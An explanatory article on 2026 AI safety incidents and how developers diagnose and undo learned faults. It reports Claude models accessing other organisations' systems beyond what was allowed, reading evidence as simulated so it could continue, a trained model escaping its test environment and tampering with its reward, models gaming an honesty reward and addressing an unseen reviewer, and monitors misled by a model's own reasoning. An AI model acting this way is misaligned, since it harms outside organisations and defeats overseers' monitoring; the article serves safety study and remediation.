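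The law now requires companies to report some incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. These laws set deadlines for telling the government, but that falls well short of letting outsiders investigate. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) describes the further problem of how to deal with serious incidents in testing and training that don't threaten an imminent catastrophe. A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice came closer to METR's proposal. It called for companies to report the chain of events behind an incident and analyse its root cause, but the EU had not yet explained how to do the analysis.

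### A diagnosis that changed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside contractor's test environment had been left connected. In its written reasoning, Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour.

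In September Anthropic revised that diagnosis. It had found a fourth incident in records that its first search missed, then scanned about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious. Its researchers also reran Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, from various points in the transcript with the evidence altered. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw the same evidence without the earlier context.

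Anthropic now thinks that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and was reckless about the harm. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warns that a bad action alone doesn't prove bad motives, because closer study has usually found an innocent explanation. In Anthropic's case, closer study overturned an innocent explanation that relied on the model's account of itself. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. OpenAI's monitoring also relies partly on reading models' reasoning.

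Anthropic searched its training data back to the Claude 4 models and found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. Examples appeared in training but did not become more common over time, so the rewards were probably not encouraging them directly. Adding more alignment training reduced the fault on a held-out test, so Anthropic may have a remedy even though it doesn't know the cause.

Newer models seem better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The improvement has not been steady, since Mythos 5 did worse than other Claude models on several related tests. The successors also took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show what they would do to a real company.

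METR is also investigating these incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic lasts eight weeks, and Anthropic can extend it with METR's consent. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. METR's list of publications up to 5 November included no report on the incidents.

Anthropic already suspected that flawed training tasks had contributed to the incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company tested this by deliberately training a model on 80 real tasks or task environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models did anything as severe. This is strong evidence that rewarded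 cheating can cause such behaviour, although Yudelson and Ivanov found no spread from cheating to such behaviour in the open models they trained. The test doesn't establish what caused the real incidents, because the flawed tasks were then mixed with much other training.

### Going back to before the fault

Once a model has learned a fault, developers can train it further and hope that the fault goes away, or they can return to a saved copy from before it appeared. Anthropic's Sam Bowman built a plan around the second option in 2025. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* is named after the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter, and works as follows:

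1. Developers train the model and check it at several stages, using many different methods.
2. If a check finds a warning sign, they look for the approximate cause, for example by testing copies saved at different stages.
3. They go back as far as necessary, change the training and try again.
4. They repeat this until the warning signs stop, then release the model gradually and keep watching it.

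Bowman wants the second step to find a change that treats the cause "rather than simply masking the first symptoms". Going back to a copy of the model saved before it learned the fault helps with this, because there is no fault in that copy for the change to hide or bypass.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training because the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was earning a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic changed the tasks and resumed training from an earlier copy of the model. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged over 10 per cent of its task environments for problems such as cheating or faulty set-ups, and put them back only after repairing them. Anthropic admits that it missed some problems,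 partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automatic checks as false alarms.

Bowman's main worry is that repeating the loop selects for models that pass the checks. Suppose that good models always pass and that the checks miss one bad model in ten. If half of all attempts produce a good model, about 9 per cent of the models that pass will be bad, but if only one attempt in a hundred does, about 91 per cent will be. Developers don't know how often their attempts produce good models, but a long run of failures suggests that they rarely do, so a model that finally passes on the thirtieth attempt deserves more suspicion than one that passes on the second. Bowman thinks that developers with many good, varied checks might safely repeat the loop thousands of times, but that with only two or three checks even a handful of attempts could be too many.

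The plan also assumes that some known method would detect a dangerous fault in time. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave. They had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real or simulated. Nobody had thought of such a test, though Anthropic has since built one.

A 2026 proposal called the rewind-fix-check loop tries to deal with this. It comes from the testing of computer chips and self-driving cars, and builds on *Coverage-driven alignment*. Developers return to the last version they trust, try a better way of training, and check the result under heavy pressure before going on. The main addition to Bowman's plan is a map of the situations a model might face, sorted by features such as what someone asks for and who is asking. After each failure, developers add new features to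 the map and create tests for them, instead of repairing only that case. They also record untested combinations of features as remaining risk.

Such a map can still omit a feature that nobody has imagined. Returning to an earlier version of a model also takes time and computing power, and developers have to know which version to trust. OpenAI's agents left their first note for one another during training on 12 May, but the company did not understand what this meant until after the attack. If it had returned in July to a June version that seemed sound, that version might already have learned the habit of leaving notes.
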